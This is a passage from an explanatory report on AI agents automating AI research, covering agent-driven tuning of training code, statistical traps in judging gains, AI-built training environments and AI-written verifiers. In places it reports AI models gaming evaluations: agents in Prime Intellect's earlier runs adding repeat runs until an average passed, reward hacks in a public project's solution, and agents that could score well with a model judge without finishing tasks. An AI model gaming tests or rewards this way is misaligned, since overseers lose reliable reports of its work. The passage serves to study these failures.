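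Karpathy had already tuned this code by hand. Over about two days, the agent tried roughly 700 changes to a 12-layer model and found about 20 that lowered the loss. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the gains added up and carried over to a 24-layer model. The time needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

A second round cut the time to 1.65 hours. Karpathy described it in a forum exchange (achierius and karpathy, 2026) after the user achierius asked what the agent had done that an automatic tuning program couldn't. Karpathy had told the agent to look for ideas in a related public project. Most of what it tried was tuning, but it also wrote new code to change the network's architecture, and some of those changes helped.

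Critics raised a similar objection when the first results came out, pointing out that Google, Microsoft and others have for years used AutoML, the automatic search for good architectures and settings. But Kahn explains that AutoML programs tend to pick changes at random or by an evolutionary algorithm, while Karpathy's agent can read research papers and form a hypothesis about what to try. The loop isn't recursive in any strong sense, because the agent was improving a much smaller model than the one it runs on.

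### A 52-fold speed-up

Anthropic runs a similar test every time it releases a model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. A later model, Mythos 5, reached 69.61 times, according to the training company Data Science Dojo.

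Anthropic warns against reading these multiples as real-world training speed-ups, because they depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Code that spends 98% of its time on avoidable work becomes 50 times faster when all of that work is removed, but this gain is available only once. A company that spends huge sums on training has presumably removed most such waste already. The test does show how quickly the models have improved on one fixed task, and that they now do far better on it than a person does in a working day.

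That lead doesn't extend to AI research as a whole. In its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic judges that the model "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers".

### Code that people have already tuned

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight GPUs. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reviewed the contest's history. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Simple and moderately difficult changes, such as adopting a newly released library, accounted for about 21-fold of that speed-up.

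Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One of these agents discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. METR found no deep new ideas among the four, but these records looked much like recent human contributions. Four records are too few for a comparison, and the contest's history omits failed attempts, so it doesn't show how many ideas an agent tried for each success.

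In June 2026 a company named Recursive published *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, which reports results from an automated research system that runs many lines of experiment in parallel. The table gives the three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Goal | Previous best | Recursive's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat autoresearch | Lowest BPB after five minutes on one GPU | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Shortest time to a loss of 3.28 | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
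| SOL-ExecBench | Fast kernels for 235 operations, where 1.0 is the estimated hardware limit | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The NanoChat result beat a public project in which dozens of people and hundreds of their agents had worked on Karpathy's task. Recursive says its solution matched the quality of Karpathy's original overnight run in roughly 1.3 times less training time than the project's best solution. On the speedrun, which people had been making faster for two years, the gain was 2.8%. That figure may be a better guide than the 52-fold one to how much agents can improve well-tuned code.

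Whether such a gain is worth the money depends on what people would charge for it. METR (2026) interviewed two prolific speedrun contributors and estimated that each further 1% takes about 16 hours of work, or very roughly \$2,500. It then ran six agents on the speedrun, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds, and looked for each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget $x$ at which the agent's gain equals what the same money would buy in human work:

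$$g_{\text{agent}}(x) = \frac{x}{\$2{,}500} \times 1\%.$$

The horizon is the budget below which agents are a better buy than people. METR found horizons between \$0 and \$3,000, even though it spent more than \$10,000. A horizon of \$3,000 corresponds to a gain of about 1.2%. METR concludes that agents working alone don't have dramatic effects on this contest, but leaves open the possibility that people working with agents could do much better. Its set-up was probably wasteful, since the agents had continuous access to a large group of GPUs and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects that greater efficiency would cut costs without changing the horizons much.

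Newer models have done better on a variant of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds and mainly allows changes to the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that in May, after about 10,000 training runs, Claude Opus 4.7 set a record of 2,930 steps, against a human best of 2,990. By August, a human claim of 2,600 was awaiting confirmation. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* then tested 18 models without internet access, starting from a baseline of 3,290 steps. The best, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 in 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human claim of 2,600.

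None of the 153 attempts produced a fundamentally new method, and the models mostly found the same ideas. Prime Intellect attributes much of the difference between the models to how they handled noisy results.

### Gains that come from luck

Suppose an agent tests 700 changes, none of which has any effect, and its test mistakes a useless change for an improvement one time in twenty. The agent will then report about

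$$700 \times 0.05 = 35$$

improvements. Each looks respectable taken alone, because one in twenty is a common standard of evidence in science. The trouble comes from applying it 700 times.

The problem remains even if some of the changes help. If 20 of the 700 changes help and the test detects 80% of those, the agent finds 16 real gains and 34 false ones (5% of the other 680), so about two thirds of the gains it finds are false.

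When a loop keeps any edit that beats the best score so far, each lucky score raises the score that later edits must beat. If no edit has any effect, the $k$-th edit beats the original code and all earlier edits with probability $1/(k+1)$. Over 700 edits, this adds up to about six apparent improvements, and luck alone makes the final score about three standard deviations better than the original code's average.

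Something like this happened in METR's experiment. The score histories of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed steady progress, but when METR retested their final code, it was no better than the code they had started with. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains, although their raw histories overstated those gains too.

The basic remedy is to repeat the run with different seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. Averaging $n$ runs shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. In Prime Intellect's test, an agent that claims a record has to train its version eight times, and the average loss has to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. Prime Intellect puts the chance of passing by luck at roughly one in a thousand. With normally distributed noise, that means the margin of 0.00141 is about 3.1 standard errors, so the standard deviation $\sigma$ of a single run is about

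$$\sigma \approx \frac{0.00141 \times \sqrt{8}}{3.1} \approx 0.0013.$$

A single run would have to beat the target by 0.004 to give the same confidence as the eight-run test. Even if an agent made 700 useless claims, fewer than one would pass the eight-run test on average.

In earlier experiments at Prime Intellect, models passed the statistical test by abusing the number of runs. An agent that can keep adding runs until the average falls below the threshold has far more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck. Prime Intellect therefore fixed the number of runs and the seeds, and put them where agents can't change them. Schmid argues more generally in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that a score stops being evidence once the agent can edit the evaluator.

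Running every idea eight times would quickly use up the budget, so the better models tried an idea once, repeated borderline results on three seeds, and did eight runs only when a record looked likely. In 42 of about 100 attempts, the model found that running two versions on the same seed removes much of the noise from the comparison. Weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after one bad run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that an idea didn't work.

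Stronger models also went back to old results. A change that helped earlier may do nothing once the rest of the code has changed, and a rejected idea may start to work. The Chinese model Kimi K3 removed two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new mechanism made them useless. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that helped together even though each one hurt on its own.

Prime Intellect's ranking is subject to the same noise. Two attempts by the same model finished about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, so the 10-step gap between second-place Opus 5 and third-place Kimi K3 could easily be due to chance. Fable 5's lead of almost 200 steps is less likely to be due to chance, though Prime Intellect picked each model's most promising attempt and ran some much longer than others.

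The proof a change needs depends on the kind of change. In a contest to train the best small model in ten minutes, OpenAI requires a new record to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats (a unit of loss), with the gain significant at the 0.01 level over repeated runs. OpenAI waives this requirement for changes that make the code faster without altering the machine learning, which are similar to kernel improvements.

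### Held-out data and larger models

Repeating a run doesn't help if the agent has adapted the code to the validation text. The model never trains on that text, but the agent sees a score on it after every run and uses the score to decide which changes to keep. After hundreds of decisions, some of the changes it kept may improve results on that text and little else. A second held-out test, whose scores the agent never sees, can detect this. In Karpathy's experiment, the time to match GPT-2 partly served as such a test, because it depends on a set of standard tests rather than the validation loss that the agent was lowering.

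A single retest removes most false gains. If the agent in the earlier example retests its 50 discoveries with an independent test of the same quality, about 13 of the 16 real gains pass, but only about 2 of the 34 false ones do.

Even a real gain on a small model may disappear on a large one. A five-minute run rewards whatever helps a model learn fast at the start, which may not matter in a run that lasts months. The best settings also shift with size. Suppose a change makes training 1.10 times as fast for a model with 124 million weights, the size used in the speedrun, and this factor shrinks by 4.5% with every tenfold increase in size. For a model with 124 billion weights, the factor is

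$$1.10 \times 0.955^3 \approx 0.96,$$

so the same change now slows training down. No amount of repetition on the small model would reveal this.

Some ideas found at small scale also work in large models. Muon, an optimizer that first appeared in the speedrun, was later used to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. METR expects that tricks which work only at small scale probably won't transfer, citing research by Gundlach and colleagues that found the biggest efficiency gains come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. In Anthropic's safety research, agents found a very effective way for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but Anthropic says the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models".

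Karpathy's 20 changes passed one such test, carrying over from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one, but both models are tiny by the standards of an AI company. According to Kahn, he expects the leading companies to have swarms of agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". Each step up costs more, so companies can test fewer ideas. METR notes that a company may have to spend millions of dollars on computing before it is clear how a new pretraining method affects a frontier model.

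### The score, the budget, the starting code and the decision to adopt

People chose the score in all of these experiments. A low validation loss on a small model is a proxy for what a company wants, which is a large model that is good at useful work. It works well as a target because it is easy to measure and hard to fake, but the need for such a score limits which problems agents can work on this way. Even with this score, Recursive had to remove minor reward hacks from the public project's best solution before comparing it with its own.

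People also set the budget, and the budget affects which changes score best. The five-minute limit on each run favours designs that learn quickly, and an overall limit on time or money determines how many ideas an agent can try and how often it can repeat each test.

The starting code largely determines how big the gains look, as the difference between 52-fold and 2.8% suggests. That code may also be the easiest of these things for AI to supply. When Recursive gave its system a deliberately basic program instead of Karpathy's tuned one, the system lowered the loss from 1.059 to 0.9344 BPB, slightly better than the public project's best. The underlying models may already have learned many of the techniques from published work, so the result doesn't show that they could have invented them.

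Finally, people decide which changes to adopt. METR judged that even for the best models in its experiment, only about 70% of the changes met the speedrun maintainer's standard for inclusion in the shared code. On a project of a few hundred lines, someone can undo a poor change and train again in minutes. At an AI company, adopting a change may commit months of computing to a method that has only worked on small models.

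## Building training environments with AI

A search for a faster kernel or better training code can run for weeks on one problem, but post-training needs thousands of different problems, each with an environment to work in and a way to score the result. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026), a paper from Amazon, argues that the shortage of such environments now holds back the training of agents more than the learning algorithm does. Handmade environments are expensive and static, and they may end up in the training data of later models, which can then recall the answers.

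### How training uses up its tasks

A model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all pass or all fail, as in the date-function example. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, a group of $G$ attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

A group of eight attempts has a 99% chance of including both a success and a failure if the model solves the task half the time, 57% if it solves it 10% of the time, and only 8% if it solves it 1% of the time. To get one such useful group, a company would need about 104 attempts on average at the 1% task, against just over eight at the 50% task. A task the model solves 99% of the time is just as wasteful, because swapping the success and failure rates doesn't change the chance of getting both.

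More attempts help with hard tasks. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts and a 72% chance in 128, which may be why some of Barber and Denain's interviewees allowed that many before rejecting a task. Rare successes also count for more in the full GRPO formula, which Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, give in their survey of the field:

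$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A success scores about 2.6 if it is the only one in eight attempts, but 1 if four of the eight succeed.

Successful training raises $p$, so it gradually uses up its tasks. A task that the model solves 30% of the time gives a useful group 94% of the time, but this falls to 34% once the model solves it 95% of the time. A company can save very hard tasks for a later, stronger model, but this only works if the current model fails them because they are difficult and not because they are broken.

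Replacing tasks by hand soon becomes expensive. Noronha and colleagues estimate that an expert-made task costs \$500–1,000, including the setting, the verifier and quality checks, while their system makes one for \$2–5. For 10,000 tasks, that is \$5–10 million against \$20,000–50,000. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of about two hours of human work per task. At that rate, 10,000 tasks would take one person about ten years.

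### One office task from start to finish

Noronha and colleagues follow one task through their system, AutoGym. The task begins with a short description of a business and a list of tools. The business is a manufacturer that buys parts from 200 suppliers in 14 countries, and the tools let an agent list the company's datasets, look at their columns and run code.

AutoGym starts with a blueprint of the solution to ensure that the task has one, whereas many generators write a question first and then look for an answer. In one task, a language model invents a user, Marcus Caldwell, who buys metals for the company and wants to know whether his Asia-Pacific suppliers deliver on time. The agent must select the right deliveries from a log, calculate the share that arrived on time, look up the share that company policy requires, and compare the two.

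The blueprint also specifies some traps:

- Eight deliveries still carry the Asia-Pacific label although the company has moved them to another region.
- Twelve deliveries carry a category name that the company no longer uses.
- A second policy sets a threshold of 85%, but for a different measure.
- The log shows only 50 rows at a time, and the agent needs 96.

AutoGym then creates the setting, a delivery log with 800 rows and a policy table with 200. Next, it writes a request from Marcus, who says that something seems off in last week's report and asks whether his suppliers are "actually hitting the mark this quarter". He doesn't name the quarter, the measure or the threshold. AutoGym keeps a list of everything it has left out of the request and checks that the agent can find each item in the data.

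The system calculates the correct answer by running the blueprint's solution on the finished tables. Of the 96 relevant deliveries, 78 were on time, or 81.25%, so the suppliers fall short of the 90% the policy requires. Because the answer comes from the finished tables, it matches the data even if the model made a mistake when filling them in.

The verifier checks for the right policy, the right conclusion and the right rate to within one percentage point. It also checks whether the agent avoided the traps, because an agent can make a mistake and still reach the correct conclusion. For example, an agent that used the 85% threshold would still conclude that the suppliers were falling short. If six or seven of the eight moved deliveries were on time, including them would change the rate by only half a point, which is within the tolerance.

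A validation step then checks for missing data, requirements the agent can't meet and other equally defensible answers, and AutoGym rebuilds whichever part is at fault. In one set of 350 office tasks, 280 remained after three rounds of repair. A task counted as hard if Claude Opus 4.6's average score over eight attempts was below 0.30, and easy if it was at least 0.80. The number of hard tasks fell from about 200 (57%) to 109 (39%), while the number of easy ones rose from 105 to 143. Repair had therefore turned some tasks that only looked hard into easy ones, as well as removing others.

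Finally, the system makes the next batch easier in areas where the model scores below 0.30 and harder where it scores above 0.80. In the procurement example, agents often chose the wrong policy or read only the first page of the log, so the next batch contains more traps of those two kinds.

The table shows how Opus 4.6 did on tasks from several sources. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes an earlier generator that starts from a list of tasks, then builds a database, tools and checking code for them.

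| Source of the tasks | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 21.5% | 12.4% | 66.1% |
| Agent World Model | 4% | 6% | 90% |
| AutoGym, easier settings | 10% | 34.7% | 55.3% |
| AutoGym, harder settings | 39% | 10% | 51% |

AutoGym's harder settings produced far more hard tasks but also reduced the middle group to 10%. The easier settings might be better for training, since more than a third of their tasks fall in the range where mixed results are likely. A task that the model solves 20% of the time still gives a useful group 83% of the time, but the hard category also includes tasks that the model never solves. Difficulty also depends on the model. For the weaker gpt-oss-120b, 70% of the second AutoGym set was hard, and more of the set would probably be easy for current models than for Opus 4.6.

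Other developers create new tasks by modifying environments that already work. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes writing new tasks for an existing environment, adding faults to it and making it harder. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) describes a system that makes each task harder, easier or more varied depending on how well the current agent performs, and accepts the new version only after a reference solution passes.

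Noronha and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on 600 instruction-following tasks generated by AutoGym, and its reward rose over 500 training steps. They report no outside test, so the model may have adapted to these tasks without getting better at other work.

### Cheaper settings and stronger checks

ClawEnvKit costs even less. Li, Li and colleagues used it to produce 1,040 environments with \$80 of model use, or less than eight cents each. In the tasks, the agent works with imitations of services such as email and calendars. One model turns a request, such as one for ten email tasks, into a list of actions, objects and constraints. A second model writes the tasks, the data and the scoring rules, and a validator checks that everything on the list appears somewhere in what the second model wrote.

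ClawEnvKit's low price comes with a weaker guarantee that its tasks can be solved. A model reads each task once and looks for impossible requests, such as one for tomorrow's emails, whereas AutoGym carries out the solution. Li, Li and colleagues used their environments to compare existing models and didn't train one, so their results don't yet show whether the environments are useful for training.

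AI-generated environments often have defects that a quick reading may miss. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model create 500 websites, including shops and banks, with 15–30 pages each. The average site had 12.4 defects, and only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed. Links led to missing pages, a price field contained "TBD", a product cost \$49 on one page and \$59 on another, and an "Add to cart" button didn't respond.

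Ordinary programs can find broken links, but repairs based on these checks alone raised the share of solvable tasks to just 53.2%. Zhang and colleagues therefore added language models that look for contradictions and try to trace a path through each task. Their system first repairs the defects that cause others. Three rounds of repair raised the solvable share to 90.7%, and the full method reached 94.8%. If a company trained equally on all the unrepaired tasks, more than half its attempts would be on tasks that no agent could finish.

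Zhang and colleagues then trained a very small model, with fewer than 10 million weights, on the repaired sites and tested it elsewhere. It solved 18.6% of a selection of tasks from WebArena, a test with realistic websites, compared with 12.4% for the same model trained on unrepaired sites. On two simpler tests, it scored 43.8% compared with 29.6% (WebShop) and 55.4% compared with 38.9% (MiniWoB++). Part of the gain came from rewards for partial progress. When rewarded only for finishing, the model trained on repaired sites scored 14.7% on WebArena, 37.2% on WebShop and 48.5% on MiniWoB++. Repair appears to help even without rewards for partial progress, although a model this small is a poor guide to how a large language model would respond.

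In *Democratizing Tool Learning*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) train agents without a working website or database. Qwen3-8B, a free model with 8 billion weights, writes the tasks, plays the user, makes up the tools' responses and scores the agent's attempts. Tang and colleagues argue that the responses don't have to be true. An agent can learn to give a weather service the right city and date even if the weather it gets back is made up.

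In one experiment, Qwen3-8B trained in settings simulated by a copy of itself. The copy could give useful feedback because it was given the user's goal and the tools the task required, which the agent had to work out. On BFCL, a standard test of tool use, the agent's score for longer conversations rose from 39.9% to 46.4%. Its other five scores on outside tests rose by 1.8 to 2.6 points. These gains are small, and on one test, which has only 50 tasks, a two-point gain is one more task solved. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved on four of the six tests, stayed level on one and did slightly worse on the other.

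Tang and colleagues raised the difficulty when the average reward was above 0.5 and lowered it when the average was below 0, on a scale from −1 to 1. This adjustment mattered, because Qwen3-8B reached only 41.5% on the longer conversations when they kept the difficulty at its highest level throughout.

Tang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B in environments from Agent World Model, which run on real code and databases. Qwen3-8B's score for longer conversations hardly changed, and its score on a telecoms customer-service test fell from 15.8% to 12.3%. A working database evidently doesn't guarantee useful training, although Tang and colleagues have a competing method.

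AI can also speed up existing environments. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) had a coding agent rewrite games and physics simulations to run faster. They estimate that such simulations typically take up 50–90% of training time, so eliminating that time would make training 2 to 10 times faster. Rewriting the five environments cost between 5 cents and about \$6 each. Training ran 1.5 times faster with the new version of a Game Boy emulator and about 22,000 times faster with that of a Pokémon battle simulator. The original battle simulator was a server for people to play on, one game at a time, while the new one runs thousands of battles at once on a GPU. The agent's physics simulator only matched the speed of one that Google had already optimised.

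As in kernel writing, the original program serves as a reference, but a small error can grow over thousands of steps. Karten and colleagues therefore test individual parts, then combinations of parts, then whole episodes. For a simulated running robot, the agent failed after 42 attempts with only whole-episode tests because it couldn't tell which part of the physics was wrong. With tests of individual parts, it needed five attempts. Finally, Karten and colleagues trained game-playing models in the new versions and found that they did equally well in the originals. This shows that the new versions are faithful, but it doesn't test whether the skills are useful elsewhere.

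| Method | Size or cost | How it checks that tasks work | Result outside the training setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawEnvKit | 1,040 environments for \$80 | A model reads each task | No training |
| AutoGym | \$2–5 per task | The system carries out the solution | None reported |
| Repaired websites | 500 sites, 18 minutes each | Programs and models trace a route | Better than unrepaired sites on three tests |
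| Simulation by Qwen3-8B | 30 hours of training on eight GPUs | No reference solution | Six of six scores rose for the 8B model, four of six for the 4B |
| Rewriting in faster code | \$0.05–6 per environment | Comparison with the original | Equal performance in the originals |

### Environments behind released models

Detailed training reports from several Chinese companies show that AI-built environments are in wide use. Much of the material still comes from people. Programmers on GitHub report problems (issues) and propose changes to fix them (pull requests). Together these supply a task and a human-written solution, often with tests. The AI reconstructs the program as it was before the fix and gets it running.

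*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an agent that built tens of thousands of environments, starting from millions of pairs of issues and pull requests. The Chinese company Zhipu built more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages this way, according to *GLM-5* (2026), and used both fixed rules and language models to filter out poor issue descriptions. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, lists 90,000 coding tasks based on real requests and settings. Training on code also improved the model's mathematics and general reasoning, which is evidence for the value of real coding tasks but doesn't show whether invented ones would work as well.

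Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that relies less on past bug fixes. A system plants bugs in working programs and writes a description of each one. The original code serves as a solution. One program can supply many such tasks, although planted bugs may differ from the ones programmers make.

For tasks outside programming, AI has to invent more of the environment. DeepSeek had an agent create 1,827 environments for V3.2, including their tools, tasks and solutions. On a sample of 50 of these tasks, DeepSeek's model solved 12% and the best model from another company solved 62%, so the tasks were hard for the model being trained, but most were solvable. RL on the invented tasks alone improved the model on three outside tests of tool use. This is the best evidence among these reports that invented environments can help a large model with tasks from elsewhere.

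DeepSeek has since come to rely more on synthesized environments. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) credits "essentially all" of the gains it observed to synthesized data and environments, but doesn't separate out the environments' contribution. Several agents attempt each task, and another checks the task for faults. DeepSeek's employees still influence what the system makes by supplying cases where the model failed them in their own work.

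Specialist fields need people at an earlier stage. For *Micius-Flash* (2026), a model for engineering work, experts reviewed realistic scenarios from the semiconductor industry before an automated system turned them into environments and tasks. People still inspected AutoGym's surviving office tasks, and the estimate of \$2–5 per task excludes the cost of that inspection. Noronha and colleagues also had people review 300 tasks from Agent World Model before comparing the two systems, and only 217 passed.

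American companies publish less about how they train their models. Toner and colleagues' example of an employee who was generating about a thousand environments with internal tools suggests that at least one of them works similarly.

### Faults that survive repair

A solvable task can still be a poor one. Noronha and colleagues warn of superficial difficulty, where complicated wording hides a simple problem. Large amounts of data can also make a task superficially difficult. In *ProgAgent* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted the same tasks in settings of four sizes. When it had to call tools one at a time, the share of tasks it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 95% in the smallest setting to 42% in the largest. When it could write programs that called the tools, the share stayed above 87%. Most of the extra difficulty came from retrieving the data piece by piece, so a developer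 could remove it by letting the model write such programs.

An assistant who received Marcus's message might reasonably ask him what "hitting the mark" meant. The agent in AutoGym can examine data but can't ask Marcus, and it earns its reward by working out what he meant. Training on many vague requests like this could teach a model to guess when it should ask. Tang and colleagues' system is better suited to teaching a model to ask, because its simulated user can answer questions.

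Generated tasks also tend to resemble each other. In a second full example from Noronha and colleagues, set in an Illinois school district, the user is a school psychologist named Marcus Bell. The users in both examples are named Marcus, are described as "methodical" and "data-driven", and suspect a mistake in a colleague's summary. In both tasks the agent has to find a threshold in a policy table and ignore a misleading one. Two examples can't show how varied the whole set is, but a model judge also scored the office tasks 80 out of 100 for diversity, one of their lowest scores.

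A large set of tasks may therefore contain far fewer distinct lessons than tasks. DeepSeek treats model-written text that adds little new information as a hidden form of duplication and removes it from its pretraining data. Tang and colleagues try to prevent similar repetition in their tasks by choosing features such as the user's expertise at random half the time, within the current difficulty level. Li, Jin and colleagues note that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment is correct but have done much less work on measuring its diversity, complexity and realism.

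Answers can leak in several ways. An agent that can open the blueprint or the verifier can copy the expected result, so AutoGym keeps both out of reach. ClawEnvKit runs its tasks without internet access. The request can also reveal too much, so AutoGym's instructions prohibit mentioning thresholds, formulas or the names of data columns in it. Tasks from public pull requests are harder to protect, because the human fix may be in the model's pretraining data.

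Some faults are quirks of the artificial setting that a model learns to exploit or expect. Each of AutoGym's harder office tasks contains three to ten traps, so a model trained only on these tasks might waste time looking for traps in ordinary work. The model judge also found that some traps seemed out of place, and it gave its lowest score, 78, to the realism of the tools.

New tasks from the same generator may not reveal this problem, since they share its quirks. *MintAct* (2026) describes an agent for operating phones and computers that trains in environments made by a coding agent. The developers held out some tasks for testing, but the same model judge sets both the training rewards and the test scores. An agent that learned to get high scores from the judge without finishing the task would do well on both. The repaired websites had a stricter test, because WebArena, WebShop and MiniWoB++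 each came with its own scoring. The gains were largest on WebShop and MiniWoB++, which Zhang and colleagues say resemble the training sites more closely, and smallest on WebArena.

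## Writing verifiers and success conditions with AI

Training an agent on a task it can't finish mostly wastes computing time. A faulty verifier can do more harm, because the agent may learn to do the wrong thing. AI now writes many verifiers, often together with the task and its environment, and some are much more trustworthy than others.

### From a wish to a checking program

Suppose a company wants an agent that can find people a cheap apartment online. No program can check for that directly, so somebody has to turn the goal into a success condition and write a verifier that tests it. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had AI do both. They gave screenshots of real websites to a coding agent running on GPT-5.2, which built working copies with their own databases for about \$3.60 each.

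Language models then wrote 7,400 tasks for 149 of these sites. In one task, on a copy of an apartment-rental site, the agent must sort the listings in Columbus, Ohio, by price and give the name and minimum monthly price of the first. A short validation program included with the task queries the site's database for the cheapest Columbus listing, which shows that the task is possible and supplies the right answer. The verifier then checks that the agent's answer includes "Reed-Hill Apartments", the name the program found.

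Each step narrows the original request. "Cheap" now means the lowest minimum price, even if that price is for a shared room. An agent that read every listing without sorting the list would also pass. A verifier that only checked that the answer contained the right name would accept an answer naming every apartment building in the city.

For tasks that change something, such as placing an order, the verifier can inspect the database afterwards. Zhang and colleagues used this method on their generated shopping and banking sites. An agent earned credit for progress recorded in the database, regardless of what it said it had done. Each site rejected any update that broke the site's rules.

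Four graduate students checked a sample of 30 tasks for Chae and colleagues. They found that 90% of the tasks were possible but only 76% of the verifiers were correct. With so few tasks, the true share of correct verifiers could be 15 points higher or lower. The most common fault was an outdated stored answer, which occurred when a site reset its database and filled it with new random data. Rerunning the validation program fixes this. Chae and colleagues stress that their verifiers are deterministic, meaning that they always give the same verdict on the same result, but that verdict can still be wrong.

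The verifiers were still good enough to select training data. Chae and colleagues kept the attempts that passed and trained two small models to imitate them. On a version of the WebArena test, one model's success rate rose from 7.9% to 13.9% and the other's from 3.0% to 12.7%. The training may have worked because an out-of-date answer mostly makes a verifier reject correct attempts, which removes good examples but adds few bad ones.

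### Five kinds of verifier

The table shows how each kind of verifier could check an answer to the question "What is the largest prime number below 1,000?" The correct answer is 997.

| What the verdict rests on | How the check works |
|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker confirms every step of a proof that 997 is the answer |
| Execution or tests | A program tries to divide 997, 998 and 999 by smaller numbers |
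| Reference answer | A program compares the answer with a stored "997" |
| Rubric and model judge | A model applies written criteria, such as "explains why 999 is not prime" |
| Model judge alone | A model reads the answer and decides whether it seems right |

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a wrong proof has very little chance of passing. AI can write both the proof and the formal statement to be proved, and the statement is the weak point. For example, if a statement meant to say that a function sorts a list only requires the output to be in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. *Checking the Checkers*, which surveys 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an audit of five formal benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could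 prove. One system translated ordinary answers into formal statements before proving them, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right.

Tests check only particular cases, so they can miss faults in others. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites Rajan's audit of two sets of coding tasks used in RL. On 25–28.5% of the tasks, the tests accepted at least one wrong solution. Models can write additional tests, but these may reject correct solutions. According to *Checking the Checkers*, 61.9% of the tests that models wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the known correct fix.

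AI does much better when the success condition is narrow. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write checking programs for individual mathematical claims, and trained a model to find counterexamples. An author with graduate training in the relevant fields independently judged 177 of the model's attempts. The verifiers were right about 99 of the 101 attempts they accepted and 74 of the 76 they rejected, or 97.7% overall. Such a program only has to check whether one proposed example has certain properties, while the tests for a bug fix have to cover many different ways the fix could be wrong.

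Programs can also reward partial progress. In Eureka, an early example that Ma, Liang and colleagues described in 2023, GPT-4 wrote reward functions for simulated robots. A robot hand learning to spin a pen almost never succeeds by accident, so it learns very little from a simple pass or fail. GPT-4 read the simulator's code, wrote several reward functions, and revised the best one after seeing how well robots trained with it performed. Its reward functions beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. People still defined success by supplying the measure that Eureka used to compare reward functions.

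A verifier that compares answers with a reference can reject correct ones, because a correct answer can take many forms. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested widely used mathematics verifiers on rewritten versions of correct answers. The best set-up accepted 95.2% of them and the worst 53.8%, a gap due mostly to how they handled spaces. One also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, perhaps because it allowed a small percentage error.

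Rule-based checkers like these rarely accept a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, but they reject 7–14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42–65% in general science. A language model is more flexible but can accept many more wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that on one mathematics test, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A system called TinyV combines the two by consulting a small model only when the rules reject an answer. This improved the trained model's scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. AI can also produce the references, as AutoGym did by running its solution on the finished tables.

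Many useful tasks have no single right answer. For these, one model can write a rubric and another can apply it, but the judge may misapply a criterion, and the rubric may leave out something important. In one study of medical answers, a weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria, measured against a panel of leading models. With a strong judge, that share didn't grow during training, yet judges that didn't use the rubric still preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts. A better judge can't correct a rubric that rewards the wrong things. Rubrics also seem to be worse when a model writes them without a reference answer. Models trained on such rubrics scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a medical test, compared with 35.9 when the rubrics were written with reference answers.

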